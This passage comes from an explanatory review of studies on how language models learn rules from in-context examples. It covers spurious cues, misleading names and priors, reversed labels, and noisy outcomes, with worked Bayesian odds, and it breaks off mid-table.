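Because the features disagree on every test text, the two h-accuracies add up to 100%, and 50% means no preference.

In January 2023, the team tested two versions of GPT-3, davinci and text-davinci-002. OpenAI had trained the second further to follow instructions. Both generally classified reviews by sentiment rather than by length, subject or the presence of the word "food". With online comments, neither showed a clear preference between toxicity and features such as the religion or gender mentioned.

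Davinci and text-davinci-002 differed on pairs of sentences, where the usual task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. Davinci often used a different feature. When it could classify the pairs by whether the text came from a government document or from fiction, it did so on 87.9% of test items. Text-davinci-002 favored the usual task in every comparison, possibly because its extra training had included similar tasks, but this tendency helps only when the user wants the usual task.

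The examples fitted both features, so none of this counts as error. Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards one feature. They used meaningful labels (such as "short" and "long" in place of 0 and 1), an instruction naming the feature, and a stock explanation after each example. They also replaced half of the 16 examples with ones where the features disagreed and the label followed the intended feature. The table shows how often text-davinci-002 then followed the intended feature instead of the usual sentence-pair task.

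| Prompt | Government or fiction | Length of second sentence | Negation in second sentence | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous examples only | 28.7% | 27.3% | 34.7% | 39.2% |
| Meaningful labels | 95.5% | 22.8% | 33.8% | 36.0% |
| Instruction | 70.7% | 34.1% | 63.4% | 35.4% |
| Explanations | 76.4% | 53.8% | 43.8% | 42.3% |
| Deciding examples | 66.0% | 40.1% | 35.4% | 51.9% |

In the last row, the past trials are enough to identify the rule, so low scores there are real errors. In the negation case, eight examples showed that the label depended on words such as "not", but the model still followed the usual task on nearly 65% of test items. Even a strong prior would not justify this. If one label in ten were wrong, each example would multiply the odds in favour of negation by 9, and all eight together would multiply them by about 43 million. A learner who began at a million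 to one for the usual task should have ended at 43 to 1 for negation.

Averaged over all the datasets, the deciding examples raised text-davinci-002's use of the less natural feature from 30.5% to 51.6%, while explanations raised it to 64.3%. Davinci responded best to the deciding examples and hardly at all to instructions. So in early 2023, telling the instruction-trained model, text-davinci-002, which feature mattered often worked better than giving it deciding examples. Apart from the stock explanations, both models had to produce the label without reasoning first, so the result is limited evidence about models that reason at length.

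### From GPT-3 to later models

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, found that larger models were more likely than smaller ones to use shortcuts in the prompt. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, found that size had no consistent effect on how easily models were misled, though the largest model in their size comparison had only 6.7 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

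Schoch and Ji gave models the longest texts from one category and the shortest from another as examples, so length predicted the label as well as meaning did. The models then did worse on texts whose length did not match their category's examples. The bias generally appeared at about eight examples and typically grew as the researchers added more, up to 32.

More examples made things worse, although an ideal learner would stay undecided while the two features agree. One possible reason is that the model reads the cue more reliably than it reads the rule. Suppose it can always tell a long text from a short one but judges correctly only 80% of the time whether two sentences are paraphrases. Each label then fits the length rule with certainty and, as far as the model can tell, fits the paraphrase rule with probability 0.8. Every example multiplies the odds in favour of length by 1/0.8, or 1.25,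 so even odds become about 36 to 1 after 16 examples. The 80% is invented, but the arithmetic shows how a model can come to favour an easy cue over a difficult rule even when every trial fits both.

Examples that separate the features do help newer models. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested models with ambiguous examples and with examples that identify the intended relation, such as the one between a country and its designated sport. Models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters both did better with the identifying examples, and the advantage generally grew with the number of examples.

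Allen and colleagues tested versions of Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude on pure ties between shape and colour, using photographs and descriptions of objects in ten shapes and four colours. The models leaned towards shape overall, as people do, and usually more strongly with photographs than with text. With text, they were more likely to go by shape when it was mentioned first, as in "an object that has shape cube and color red", than when colour was, as in "an object that has color red and shape cube".

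The researchers suggest that this comes from the way people write. A writer tends to mention the useful features, sometimes with the most useful first, whereas a photograph shows them all. A model may therefore take the order as a hint. If so, putting the colour column first in a log can lead the model to favour colour when the evidence is tied.

In one of the text tasks, GPT-4o and Claude avoided guessing whether colour or shape defined a category. After three examples with the same colour and shape, they did not extend the category's name to an object that matched in only one of these features. This reading of the evidence is defensible, because the name might require both.

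For models released since then, the evidence is mostly single cases. In one of the grid puzzles that Beger and colleagues used, the intended answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed listing the values that occurred least often and returning the second smallest. This rule fit the demonstrations and gave the right answer on the test, so an accuracy score would not have revealed the mistake. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026) reports that GPT-5 correctly stated simple rules such as "contains any red shape". On a harder pattern, GPT-5 proposed an even number of triangles and o3 proposed that all the shapes share one colour, so at least one of them had chosen the wrong feature.

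### How training can reward the cue

In *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch to learn why models take an irrelevant feature for the rule. They used transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, and gave them labelled photographs of birds instead of text. The models had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In most photographs the background, water or land, matched the type of bird.

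Each history contained up to 512 labelled examples, followed by a new bird to classify. The background did not match the bird in one example out of ten, so a full history included about 50 birds that showed the background to be unreliable. The researchers drew the new bird equally from all four combinations of bird and background. This removed the correlation without reversing it, so a model relying on the background alone would have been right half the time.

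The standard training method failed in two ways. First, the model did not use the examples it was given. Its accuracy on the combination it got wrong most often was essentially the same after 512 examples as after two. All two million training sequences used the same labels for the same birds, so the model could store the answer in its weights instead of using the examples. Second, it did considerably worse when the background did not match the bird. During training, the new bird had come from the same skewed collection as the examples, so relying on the background had usually given the right answer.

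To remove both incentives, the researchers changed how the photographs were presented in training. A separate image network had turned each photograph into a list of 768 numbers, and the researchers shuffled these numbers into a different order for each history. This made memorised answers useless, and the model began to learn from the examples, though a gap of about five percentage points remained between matching and mismatching backgrounds.

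They then added an extra bird to classify after every example, drawing these birds equally from the four combinations, and trained the model only on its answers to them. The background therefore no longer helped with any answer used in training. When they made the background much easier to detect, models trained with both changes did far better than models trained with the shuffling alone.

But the improved model had learned to ignore this particular background, not to spot unreliable cues in general. On the easier-to-detect backgrounds, which it hadn't been trained on, it classified every bird that matched its background correctly and every bird that didn't match wrongly. Its overall accuracy was also only 54.4% when the researchers had it predict the background instead of the bird.

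Variety in training helped with this. The team made new tasks from photographs of many species, giving a tenth of the examples in each category some of the other category's numerical features. A model trained on these tasks handled unfamiliar species with almost no sign of relying on the false cue, and did well on the original bird photographs. It still failed completely on the version with the strongest background signal. The models were small and the cues artificial, but the experiment shows that a model can follow a cue despite ample evidence against it in the history, if following it worked throughout training.

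An older case from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, also depended on details of training. In 2022, Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went for the gem, apparently following colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the image sent to the agent was so coarse that lines vanished about half the time, and gems only about a fifth of the time.

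The researchers fixed this in a simpler maze and trained more than 1,000 agents. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem. Screens make yellow by combining a red and a green signal, and the agents seem to have learned to look for one signal or the other. An agent that looked for the green signal would be drawn to a green line, which looks like a preference for shape. Which signal an agent used was arbitrary and could change when the researchers repeated the same training with a different random starting point. The agents' apparent preferences for colour or shape mostly reflected how the computer stores colour.

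### Does in-context learning follow the rule or the sample?

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tested full-size language models on a much larger scale, with 1.89 million predictions for each of four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5. Most of the nine tasks had exact yes-or-no rules, such as whether a string of digits contains an even number of zeros. A program generated the examples at random with certain probabilities. It then generated one test set with the same probabilities and four with increasingly different ones. The rule stayed the same, so a model that had learned it should have done about equally well on all five, provided that the problems were equally hard.

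Adding examples to the prompt, up to 100, raised accuracy and shrank the differences between models. Average accuracy usually peaked at 50 to 100 examples. The wording of the instructions mattered surprisingly little. Models given instructions made of random words eventually did almost as well as those given sensible ones, so they were learning from the examples.

Accuracy fell as the test strings became less like the examples. On average, the fall was more than three times as steep with chain-of-thought prompts, whose examples include worked steps, as with plain examples, but it varied widely between tasks. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning counts as learning but relies too heavily on spurious features of the sample.

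The evidence for that last part is indirect. The study changed the whole distribution of inputs rather than one feature at a time, so its results can't show which feature misled a model. Some of the changes may also have made the problems harder, for instance by altering the size of a maze. The conventional learning programs that de Wynter ran for comparison got worse on the shifted tests too, in every task but one. The study left out models with built-in reasoning, which de Wynter expects to do better but still have trouble when the test differs from the examples.

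*Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) found that step-by-step reasoning reduced errors when models extracted facts about drug use from clinical text, which seems to conflict with de Wynter's result for worked steps. When a text mentioned alcohol, Llama-70B wrongly reported drug use in 66.21% of cases. Asking it to reason step by step cut this to 33.79%, and giving it up to eight examples cut it to 45.52%. The model had learned to link alcohol with drugs in training, and by reasoning it could check whether the text supported that link. In de Wynter's tests, by contrast, the worked steps came from the skewed sample itself, so a model that copied them could have copied the skew too.

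### Irrelevant things in plain view

An irrelevant feature can also mislead a model even if it has never varied with the outcome. *Baba Is AI* (Cloos, Jens and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a puzzle game whose rules appear on the screen as word tiles. If the tiles read "ball is win", the player wins by going to the ball. Nothing is hidden, so the game tests whether a model can pick out the rule that applies.

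Researchers gave GPT-4o and two Gemini models ten solved examples without distractors, then tested them on new scenes with irrelevant objects or tiles. GPT-4o made no mistakes when the scene contained an irrelevant object, an irrelevant word, or both. All three models did worse when the irrelevant tiles formed a complete rule, such as "door is win" in a scene with no door. This rule had the same form as the correct one, so a model could reject it only by checking that the door was missing. In the ten examples, following the rule on the screen had always been enough. Average accuracy also fell when the researchers added a wall that did not block the player, along with tiles about walls.

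In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) gave four language models descriptions of pulley systems in drawing code and asked for each system's mechanical advantage, the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. They varied the rope width, ceiling height and pulley size, none of which affects the answer. They also added pulleys that only redirect the rope, so that a model could not get the answer by counting pulleys.

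The number of pulleys had the strongest effect on the models' estimates, pulley size had at most a weak one, and rope width and ceiling height had no significant effect. In ordinary systems, more pulleys usually mean a greater mechanical advantage, so the number of pulleys is a much more plausible cue than ceiling height. The models, from 2023 and 2024, did poorly at the task. GPT-4o did best, with 26.1% of answers exactly right, where guessing among the five possible values would give 20%, although its estimates did rise with the true value. The models were shown no past trials here either, so the shortcut must have come from what they already knew about pulleys.

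Both studies suggest that adding random clutter to a prompt is a weak test of whether irrelevant features mislead a model. The distractors that misled models either resembled the real rule or usually appeared with the right answer.

### Swapping a feature and counting the changes

A more direct test is to change one feature of an object while the rule stays fixed, and see whether the prediction changes. The history has to settle the rule first, because otherwise a changed prediction may only reflect a guess that the history allows. In the dax and fep example, suppose that shape decides the name and one name in ten is wrong. A suitable history would have two green cubes and two yellow cubes, all called daxes, and two green spheres and two yellow spheres, all called feps. "Cubes are daxes" predicts all eight names, while "green things are daxes" gets four wrong. With equal priors, the odds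 for shape over colour are 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. Rules that combine the two, such as "green or cubic", get two wrong, so the odds for shape over each of them are 81 to 1.

The tester then presents many new objects, each in several versions:

| Change | Correct response | Otherwise, the model may be |
|---|---|---|
| None (repeat the same prompt) | Same prediction | answering partly at random |
| Recolour the new object | Same prediction | using colour |
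| Turn the new cube into a sphere, or the reverse | Opposite prediction | failing to use shape |
| Exchange "green" and "yellow" in the whole prompt | Same prediction | treating one colour as special |

Suppose predictions change for 30% of objects after recolouring, but for 5% when the tester only repeats the prompt. Colour then accounts for roughly 25 percentage points of the changes. The tester also needs to change the shape, because a model that always answers "dax" would pass all the other tests. The same procedure works for material or any other feature that the rule leaves out, such as the distractor fields in AdaExploreBench.

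Few if any published studies have run this test on the leading models of 2026 with a history of past trials. The closest work changes features in other kinds of input. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), researchers removed one attribute at a time from the options that models were choosing between. Removing the attribute that best explained a model's behaviour changed its choice in 186 of 314 cases (59.2%). Removing the attribute that the model named as its reason changed the choice in only 113 (36.0%). Asking a model which feature it used is therefore a poor substitute for the swap. Repeats also matter, because the models' direct choices agreed with each other only 73.3% of the time in the study's reproducibility check.

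A tester can only swap features that someone has thought of. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for testing text classifiers, has a language model propose surface patterns that look irrelevant to the task. Each pattern comes with short code that checks whether a text contains it, and another model later writes altered versions of the texts.

Pairs of original and altered problems can also help to make a model less easily misled. In *SWEET*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of five open-weight reasoning models on 20 such pairs, then edited the models' weights to suppress the patterns associated with irrelevant material. Accuracy rose by an average of 11.8 percentage points on altered problems and 2 points on the originals. They found that the models had tended to use irrelevant conditions in their solutions or to overthink. These were ordinary reasoning problems rather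 than histories of trials, but the size of the gain suggests that irrelevant material still misled the models despite their long reasoning.

Even a well-designed test that swaps one feature can miss a cue the model uses only in certain cases. In Qin and colleagues' puzzle about keys and boxes, a GPT-5.2 agent found the true rule, that the numbers must match, but kept a misleading colour rule for keys without a number, so recolouring a numbered key would not have changed its prediction.

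## When names, hints and prior beliefs outweigh the record

The first four results for the machine fit "red" and "metal" equally well, but most people would still guess metal because they know of many devices that respond to metal and few that respond to colour. This guess relies on the meaning of the word "metal" rather than on the trials, and a model trained on human writing has probably learned the same expectation. If the history called the materials "dax" and "fep", the trials would rule out the same hypotheses, but a reader would have less reason to favour the material over the colour.

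Instructions can also create an expectation, as when someone tells a model that keys open boxes of their own colour before it has tried any. A name or a hint can therefore mislead a model without ever having varied with the outcome in past trials. Every learner needs a prior, so the expectation is a mistake only when the model keeps it after enough trials have contradicted it.

### The Box Task

Psychologists designed the Box Task to see how children solve a puzzle after a misleading lesson. Qin and colleagues analysed the attempts of 100 children aged seven to ten, then gave language models a text version. Each child first watched a video in which a teacher said that a key must match the colour of the box, and opened the red box with the red key. The child then had five minutes to open five boxes with 13 keys. In fact, the number on the key had to equal the number of shapes on the box.

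The demonstration fits both rules, because the red key has the number 1 and the red box has one moon. On the other four boxes the rules disagree:

| Box | Shapes on it | Key of the same colour | Key that opens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 moon | red, number 1 | red, number 1 |
| Pink | 2 clouds | pink, number 6 | grey, number 2 |
| White | 4 diamonds | white, number 7 | orange, number 4 |
| Purple | 3 hearts | purple, arrow | green, number 3 |
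| Blue | 5 triangles | blue, star | yellow, number 5 |

The remaining four keys open nothing, but they show a cloud, a heart, a diamond and a triangle, which tempt players to match shapes. Children could see a box's colour and type of shape immediately, but they had to pick it up to count the shapes, and thirty children never picked up a box.

Of the 100 children, 66 opened every box. Afterwards, each child chose keys for four new boxes on a screen, and only 15 consistently chose by number. Thirty chose by colour, 28 by shape and one by a wrong number, while 26 followed no clear rule. Matching colours opens only one of the five boxes and matching shapes opens none, so more than half of the children ended up with a rule that rarely or never worked.

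The right key worked every time for half of the children but only about 69% of the time on average for the other half, so a child whose pink key failed on the pink box could blame a stiff lock. Children often tried the same key on the same box twice in a row. Qin and colleagues' statistical model of the children's behaviour fitted much better when it allowed both for doubts about the keys and for new rules made up during play than when it left out either.

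### How the language models did

For the language models, each hypothesis was a short computer program that takes a key and a box and predicts whether the box will open. The system tried the key and box expected to be most informative, then had the model rewrite the program that fitted the results worst. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 worked with ten programs at a time, and GPT-5.2 needed only one. The prompt always included the teacher's false advice.

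Qin and colleagues ran the task in three versions. In the easiest, the prompt gave the number of shapes on every box and the right key always worked. In the second, the right key sometimes failed, about as often as it had for the children, and the prompt warned of this. In the hardest, the keys were unreliable and the model also had to pick up a box to learn how many shapes were on it.

The models always tried colour matching first, but 21 of the children started with a key of a different colour. GPT-5.2 found the number rule in only some runs. As the task became more uncertain, both the GPT models and the children could open all the boxes without finding the rule. DeepSeek V3.2 never found it in either version that listed the shape counts, so the researchers did not give it the hardest version.

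Some of the final programs contained the true rule alongside a false one. One GPT-5.2 program matched numbers but still matched colours for keys without a number, so it would wrongly accept the purple arrow for the purple box and the blue star for the blue box. Another GPT-5.2 program matched numbers only for the boxes it had picked up and used colour for the rest. One of DeepSeek's programs accepted a key if either its number or its shape matched, which adds four wrong pairings to the five right ones. A player can open all five boxes without testing these wrong pairings, and so can succeed at the task while keeping the false rule.

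A simpler baseline read the results so far and named the next key and box, without writing down a rule. With reliable keys and all the shape counts in the prompt, it opened every box in fewer than 15 attempts with each language model. Blind trial and error that sets aside each key once it has opened a box would take about 30 attempts on average. The baseline had therefore probably picked up some regularity, but its answers don't show which one or whether it would work on new boxes.

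### One run, step by step

In a published run of the hardest version, GPT-5.2 began with colour matching and arrived at the number rule. The last column of the table shows what an ideal learner would believe about these two rules if it started at 10 to 1 for colour because of the teacher, and knew that the right key works seven times in ten and a wrong key never works. Each failure therefore multiplies the odds of the rule that predicted success by 0.3, and if a key works, any rule that excluded it is eliminated.

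| Step | What GPT-5.2 did | Result | Ideal odds, colour to number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matched colours: white key, white box | Failed | 3 to 1 |
| 2 | Matched shapes: heart key, purple box | Failed | 3 to 1 |
| 3–6 | Picked up the purple, red, white and pink boxes | 3, 1, 4 and 2 shapes | 3 to 1 |
| 7 | Matched colours again: purple key, purple box | Failed | 0.9 to 1 |
| 8 | Picked up the blue box | 5 shapes | 0.9 to 1 |
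| 9 | Matched numbers: grey key 2, pink box | Failed, though the key was right | 3 to 1 |
| 10 | Matched numbers: red key 1, red box | Opened | 3 to 1 |
| 11 | Matched numbers: grey key 2, pink box | Opened | 0 to 1 |

GPT-5.2's return to colour matching at step 7 was reasonable, since one failure with unreliable keys is weak evidence and the ideal learner still favoured colour too. By step 9, the colour and number rules were about equally likely. Then the right key failed, and a learner with this much faith in the teacher would have gone back to colour, but GPT-5.2 kept the number rule. It had noted in its program that the numbers on the keys matched the shape counts exactly, which makes the rule more plausible than the 10-to-1 starting odds imply.

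Both rules predicted the success at step 10, as they did in the teacher's video, so it didn't show which rule was right, though it may have looked like confirmation. Only step 11 settled the question, because a grey key opened a pink box. GPT-5.2 opened all the boxes within 17 steps.

The experiment has no version without the teacher's advice, so it does not show how many extra attempts the advice caused. The true rule was also fairly simple. In these runs, the models mostly proposed matching one visible property to another, and Qin and colleagues never saw them suggest an odd rule, such as one that changes after ten attempts. This prior for simple matches helped the models once they gave up on colour, but it would have hurt them if the true rule had been odd.

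### Records without names

In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) tested what a model could work out without names, using recordings from seven small games: five grid worlds, a block-stacking task and Minesweeper. The model saw only the actions and what the player observed after each one. It had no game name, description, reward or sign that a game had ended, and neutral labels replaced the names of the data types. The researchers asked the model to describe each game's world three times, with different recordings each time.

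In every game except Minesweeper, the model always worked out what the observations consisted of and what the actions did. In the block game, it recognised that there were six blocks in stacks, that one action picked up the top block and another put it down, and that the player could see only one stack at a time. In a grid world with a locked door, it usually worked out that one number stood for a key and two others for the closed and open door, because one action changed the first door number into the second without moving the player.

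Most of its mistakes were about things the recordings could not show. It never recognised lava as dangerous, because stepping into lava ends the game and the recordings left out endings. It often mistook the player's marker for a door, a goal or some other fixed object, because the marker always appeared at the same place in the view. It never identified Minesweeper, and once guessed that it was a card-matching game. Restoring the original data-type names made no measurable difference to any of these results.

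These judgements are qualitative, and most of the games are well known. Less informative names don't necessarily stop the model from recognising a game. In a related experiment that used such names for the games and objects, the model still mentioned MiniGrid, the software behind the grid worlds, in 48 of 50 runs. The block game is better evidence because Six and colleagues wrote that version themselves.

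The researchers also had a language model turn recordings into a program that predicts the game, then used the program to plan moves. With a full description of the game in the prompt, the average reward was 0.594 in the lava world and 0.357 in the world with the locked door. With no description, it fell to zero and 0.243. Replacing meaningful names also lowered performance. A rival method, which could see the hidden state of the game during learning, lost less performance when the names were replaced, and it improved in some games. The researchers suggest that some names may have misled it, though the differences could be due to chance.

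In the block game, the model had to use a prior to fill a gap in the recordings. The gripper never tried to move past the end of the row, so the recordings didn't show whether it would stay in place or reappear at the other end. The model initially assumed, correctly, that the gripper stays in place in eight of ten runs, and that it reappears in the other two. In three of the eight, the model switched to the wrong assumption during play, and it had switched back by the last game in only one of those three. The average reward was 0.257 in games with the right assumption and zero in games with the wrong one. With the wrong assumption, 38% of actions changed nothing, compared with 6% otherwise. The record therefore contained evidence against the wrong assumption, although the gripper's narrow view made that evidence harder to interpret.

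### Invented words

Another way to remove a model's expectations is to replace familiar words with made-up ones. *Plant in Cupboard, Orange on Rably, Inat Aphone* (Jordan, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2025) does this in a text adventure where the player has to deliver household objects. In the easy version, they replaced three nouns and one verb, and explained that the verb, "to aphon", means to place something somewhere. In the medium version, they replaced nine nouns and three verbs and listed the verbs without explaining them, so the player has to try a verb and read what happens.

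The hard version replaced almost every meaningful word, and models had to change objects from one state to another. For example, typing "mator subst" makes the subst "dent". The table shows how many of 16 games each model solved, next to its result on the easy delivery task, which used ordinary words.

| Model | Ordinary words | Invented, easy | Invented, medium | Invented, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
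| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| o3-mini | 12 | 14 | 7 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 | 11 | 6 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 0 |

All these models date from early 2025 or earlier. Even then, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 47 of the 48 games with invented words, so a model could learn what the words did by using them and seeing the results. One person played five games of each type and solved them all.

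The drop in scores between the easy and medium versions doesn't establish Jordan and colleagues' conclusion that strong common-sense knowledge gets in the way of learning new words. The medium version has more invented words and withholds the explanation, so it would be harder even for a learner with no common sense. In o3-mini's nine failures on the medium version, the game ended because the model ran out of its 50 turns or broke the required format. It never declared a task finished when it wasn't. The hard version had a simpler map and no hidden objects, which helps explain why o3-mini did so much better on it.

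Misleading names can hurt a model's performance more than meaningless ones. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models (2026)* describes tests of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on a block-stacking puzzle with different names for the actions. The prompt gave the rules, so the model had to plan but not infer them. Its accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% depending on the names. Accuracy was lowest when the new names belonged together in another setting, such as planting and harvesting a garden, and higher when they did not fit together. When the names were random strings, the model recognised the familiar puzzle and translated them back to the original names.

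### Labels that mean the opposite

Earlier studies had tested how familiar words influence models, using reviews and other short texts. In 2022, Min and colleagues reported that randomly labeling the examples barely hurt a model's accuracy, which suggested that models relied on what they already knew about a task. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues put the examples in direct conflict with that knowledge by reversing every label, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and negative reviews "positive". A model that learns from the examples should then reverse its own answers.

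The small models mostly kept to the usual meaning of the labels. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, one of the larger models, fell from 90.3% correct by the usual meaning to 22.5% after about 32 reversed examples, so it was following the examples most of the time. The researchers also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no meaning to override. This reduced accuracy a lot in small models but only a little in large ones.

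Training Google's PaLM models to follow instructions, which produced Flan-PaLM, made them better at learning labels such as foo and bar but worse at learning reversed meanings for familiar labels. When answers were scored by the labels' usual meanings, so that a lower score showed more reversal, Flan-PaLM's accuracy fell only to the level of guessing at best, while PaLM's fell as low as 31%. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models (2023)* reports that further training on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow reversed labels, though none of the training tasks had reversed labels.

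Follow-up studies disagree about small models. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that a few examples cannot reverse how these models interpret a label. After eight examples with reversed labels, Llama 3.1 8B's answers on two sets of film reviews matched the reversed label 52% to 53% of the time, which is close to guessing. The paper's headline "override rate" of exactly zero is not evidence either way, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which is impossible.

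The accuracy figures suggest that reversed examples gradually weaken the model's reliance on the labels' usual meanings. Accuracy on reviews fell by 5 to 10 percentage points with one reversed example and by more than 40 with eight. Krishna Kumar did not try more than eight, so the answers might have reversed with a longer history. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers (2025)*, all the models tested learned reversed labels on one group of tasks, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model can learn them.

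A model can also give the examples too much weight. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested six small models that had no instruction training. Each prompt gave eight examples, all labeled "cat", and then described a dog. The models chose "dog" over "cat" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples had mixed labels. Changing one of the eight labels to "dog" raised the rate of "dog" choices for Qwen3-8B from zero to 42%.

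When the labels were a mix of five nonsense words, the models gave "dog" a probability below 0.2% and put 42% to 67% on the nonsense words. Liu argues that an ideal learner would ignore such labels and answer "dog". But a learner who treats the examples as a list of permitted answers would choose a nonsense word, and choosing one counted as success in the earlier foo and bar tests. The result with "cat" is the clearer failure, although eight identical labels are some evidence that the answer is always the same.

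### How much a name counts for

The label studies asked whether a model follows the words or the examples. More recent work measures how much weight it gives to each. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B on 25 formulas from science and engineering. One concerns how far a beam bends under a load. For a rectangular beam, the bending is proportional to

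1 / (width × depth³)

Doubling the width halves the bending, while doubling the depth cuts it to an eighth. Width and depth were equal in every example, so the models could not tell from the numbers which had the stronger effect. They then had to predict the bending of beams with unequal sides. A score of +1 means the predictions gave each input the role its name implies, −1 means they swapped the roles, and 0 means they favoured neither assignment.

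The median score for each type of formula was between 0.61 and 0.98 with the correct names, and 0 with neutral names. When the researchers swapped the two names, the scores turned negative overall. The models were therefore taking the missing information from the names, which is a sensible way to choose between otherwise equally good answers.

Ma and colleagues then added examples that contradicted the names. With neutral names, five such examples moved the median score from 0 to −0.86. With familiar names, the same five moved it from 0.89 to only −0.24. An ideal learner who trusted the numbers would have scored close to −1, because every example followed the swapped formula. On a task about soil strength, the predictions followed the names even when all five examples contradicted them.

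The names lost most of their influence as the number of contrary examples rose to 20. For four of the five models, the decline fitted a Bayesian learner with a strong prior. This doesn't show that the prior was reasonable, because the researchers estimated its strength from the models' own answers, so a model that updated correctly but started out far too confident would still fit. Extended reasoning might have helped the models notice the contradiction, but they answered without it.

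The strength of the prior differed greatly between models. On a scale from 0 (the names have no effect) to 1 (the examples have no effect), DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.04 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.81. When the examples could not separate the two inputs, Gemini's predictions were off by 17% and DeepSeek's by 46%. When the examples contradicted the names, a strong prior like Gemini's was a disadvantage. Which model learns better therefore depends on how often the names are right.

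### What a prior saves and what it costs

Variable names are accurate in most real data. Ma and colleagues also had the five models predict values in 20 scientific datasets, with and without the variable names. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. With five examples, the names raised the median R² by 0.343 and improved it in 93 of the 100 combinations of model and dataset. With 100 examples, the gain shrank to 0.04. The gain depended on the names describing the right columns. Shuffling them among the columns reduced it to 0.046 at five examples, and names from an unrelated field made predictions slightly worse.

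A wrong prior can do little harm if the learner updates properly. With the machine, three failed trials were enough to overturn odds of 100 to 1 for red, and seven would overturn odds of a million to one. A strong wrong prior does more harm when the history has few diagnostic trials, or when the model treats each one as weaker evidence than it is.

Removing the names from a log prevents them from misleading a model but also discards the useful information they carry. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension (2026)* found the same trade-off with neutral names in computer code. Misleading names led models to wrong answers, and no prompt or fine-tuning method tested fully fixed the problem. Names mattered less when the surrounding code was enough to determine the answer.

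A tester can give a model the same history twice, once with the real names and once with neutral ones. If the answers differ, the names influenced at least one of them. The tester can then work out which rules the trials still allow, to see whether the names broke a tie between those rules or overrode the evidence.

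## Noisy and contradictory outcomes

An expectation is hardest to change when the record is unreliable, because a learner can then dismiss any trial that doesn't fit as noise. Sometimes the learner is right to do so. Suppose the first ten trials in a new record of the machine all fit the rule "metal starts it", and none of them used a metal ball. On the eleventh trial, a metal ball fails to start it.

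The failure may be a fluke, such as one of the random reversals that the instructions mention. Something that nobody recorded may have mattered, such as a crack inside the ball. Or the rule may be wrong, and the machine may respond only to metal objects that aren't balls. (A rule that changed partway through would leave contradictions too, but then the order of the trials would matter.)

### How the noise rate decides

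The best explanation depends on how often outcomes come out wrong. Call that rate ε. The rule "metal" can account for the failed ball only as a reversed result, so it gives the failure a probability of ε. The rival rule, "metal but not balls", predicted the failure and gives it a probability of 1 − ε. Both rules predicted the first ten outcomes equally well, so those trials cancel:

odds for the rival = prior odds × (1 − ε) / ε

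Suppose that "metal" starts out 20 times as plausible as the rival because it is simpler.

| Assumed noise rate | After one metal ball fails | After a second metal ball fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5 to 1 for the rival | 490 to 1 for the rival |
| 1 in 10 | 2.2 to 1 for "metal" | 4 to 1 for the rival |
| 3 in 10 | 8.6 to 1 for "metal" | 3.7 to 1 for "metal" |

A learner should give up the rule after one failure if it trusts the record, but should keep it even after two if it expects three in ten results to be wrong. The noise can also be asymmetrical, as in the Box Task, where it affected only the correct keys.

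Repeating a trial can reveal the noise rate. If one result in ten is wrong, two runs of the same trial will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). If a third of the repeats disagree, the noise rate must be higher, or an unseen cause must be affecting the results.

An unseen cause that comes and goes at random looks like noise. A crack in a metal ball can be told apart from noise, because that ball will keep failing while other metal balls succeed. Someone at the machine can check this by trying the balls again, but a model that reads a finished log often has only an assumed noise rate to go on.

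### Rules from corrupted examples

In *Patterns Over Principles*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models find a rule when some of the evidence is false, a task they call Robust Rule Induction. For each problem, they gave a model ten examples of an input and its output, with up to three of them corrupted, and told it that some might be wrong. The model wrote the rule as a short Python program, which they ran on ten new inputs. A problem counted as solved only if all ten outputs were right.

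Some problems used functions on lists of numbers, such as sorting or filtering, and others used ciphers. The Caesar cipher shifts every letter by the same number of places, and Atbash swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on. To corrupt an example, the researchers replaced some of the numbers or letters in its output at random. The table shows the percentage of problems that models solved when they had to write the program without reasoning first.

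| Model and task | No noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
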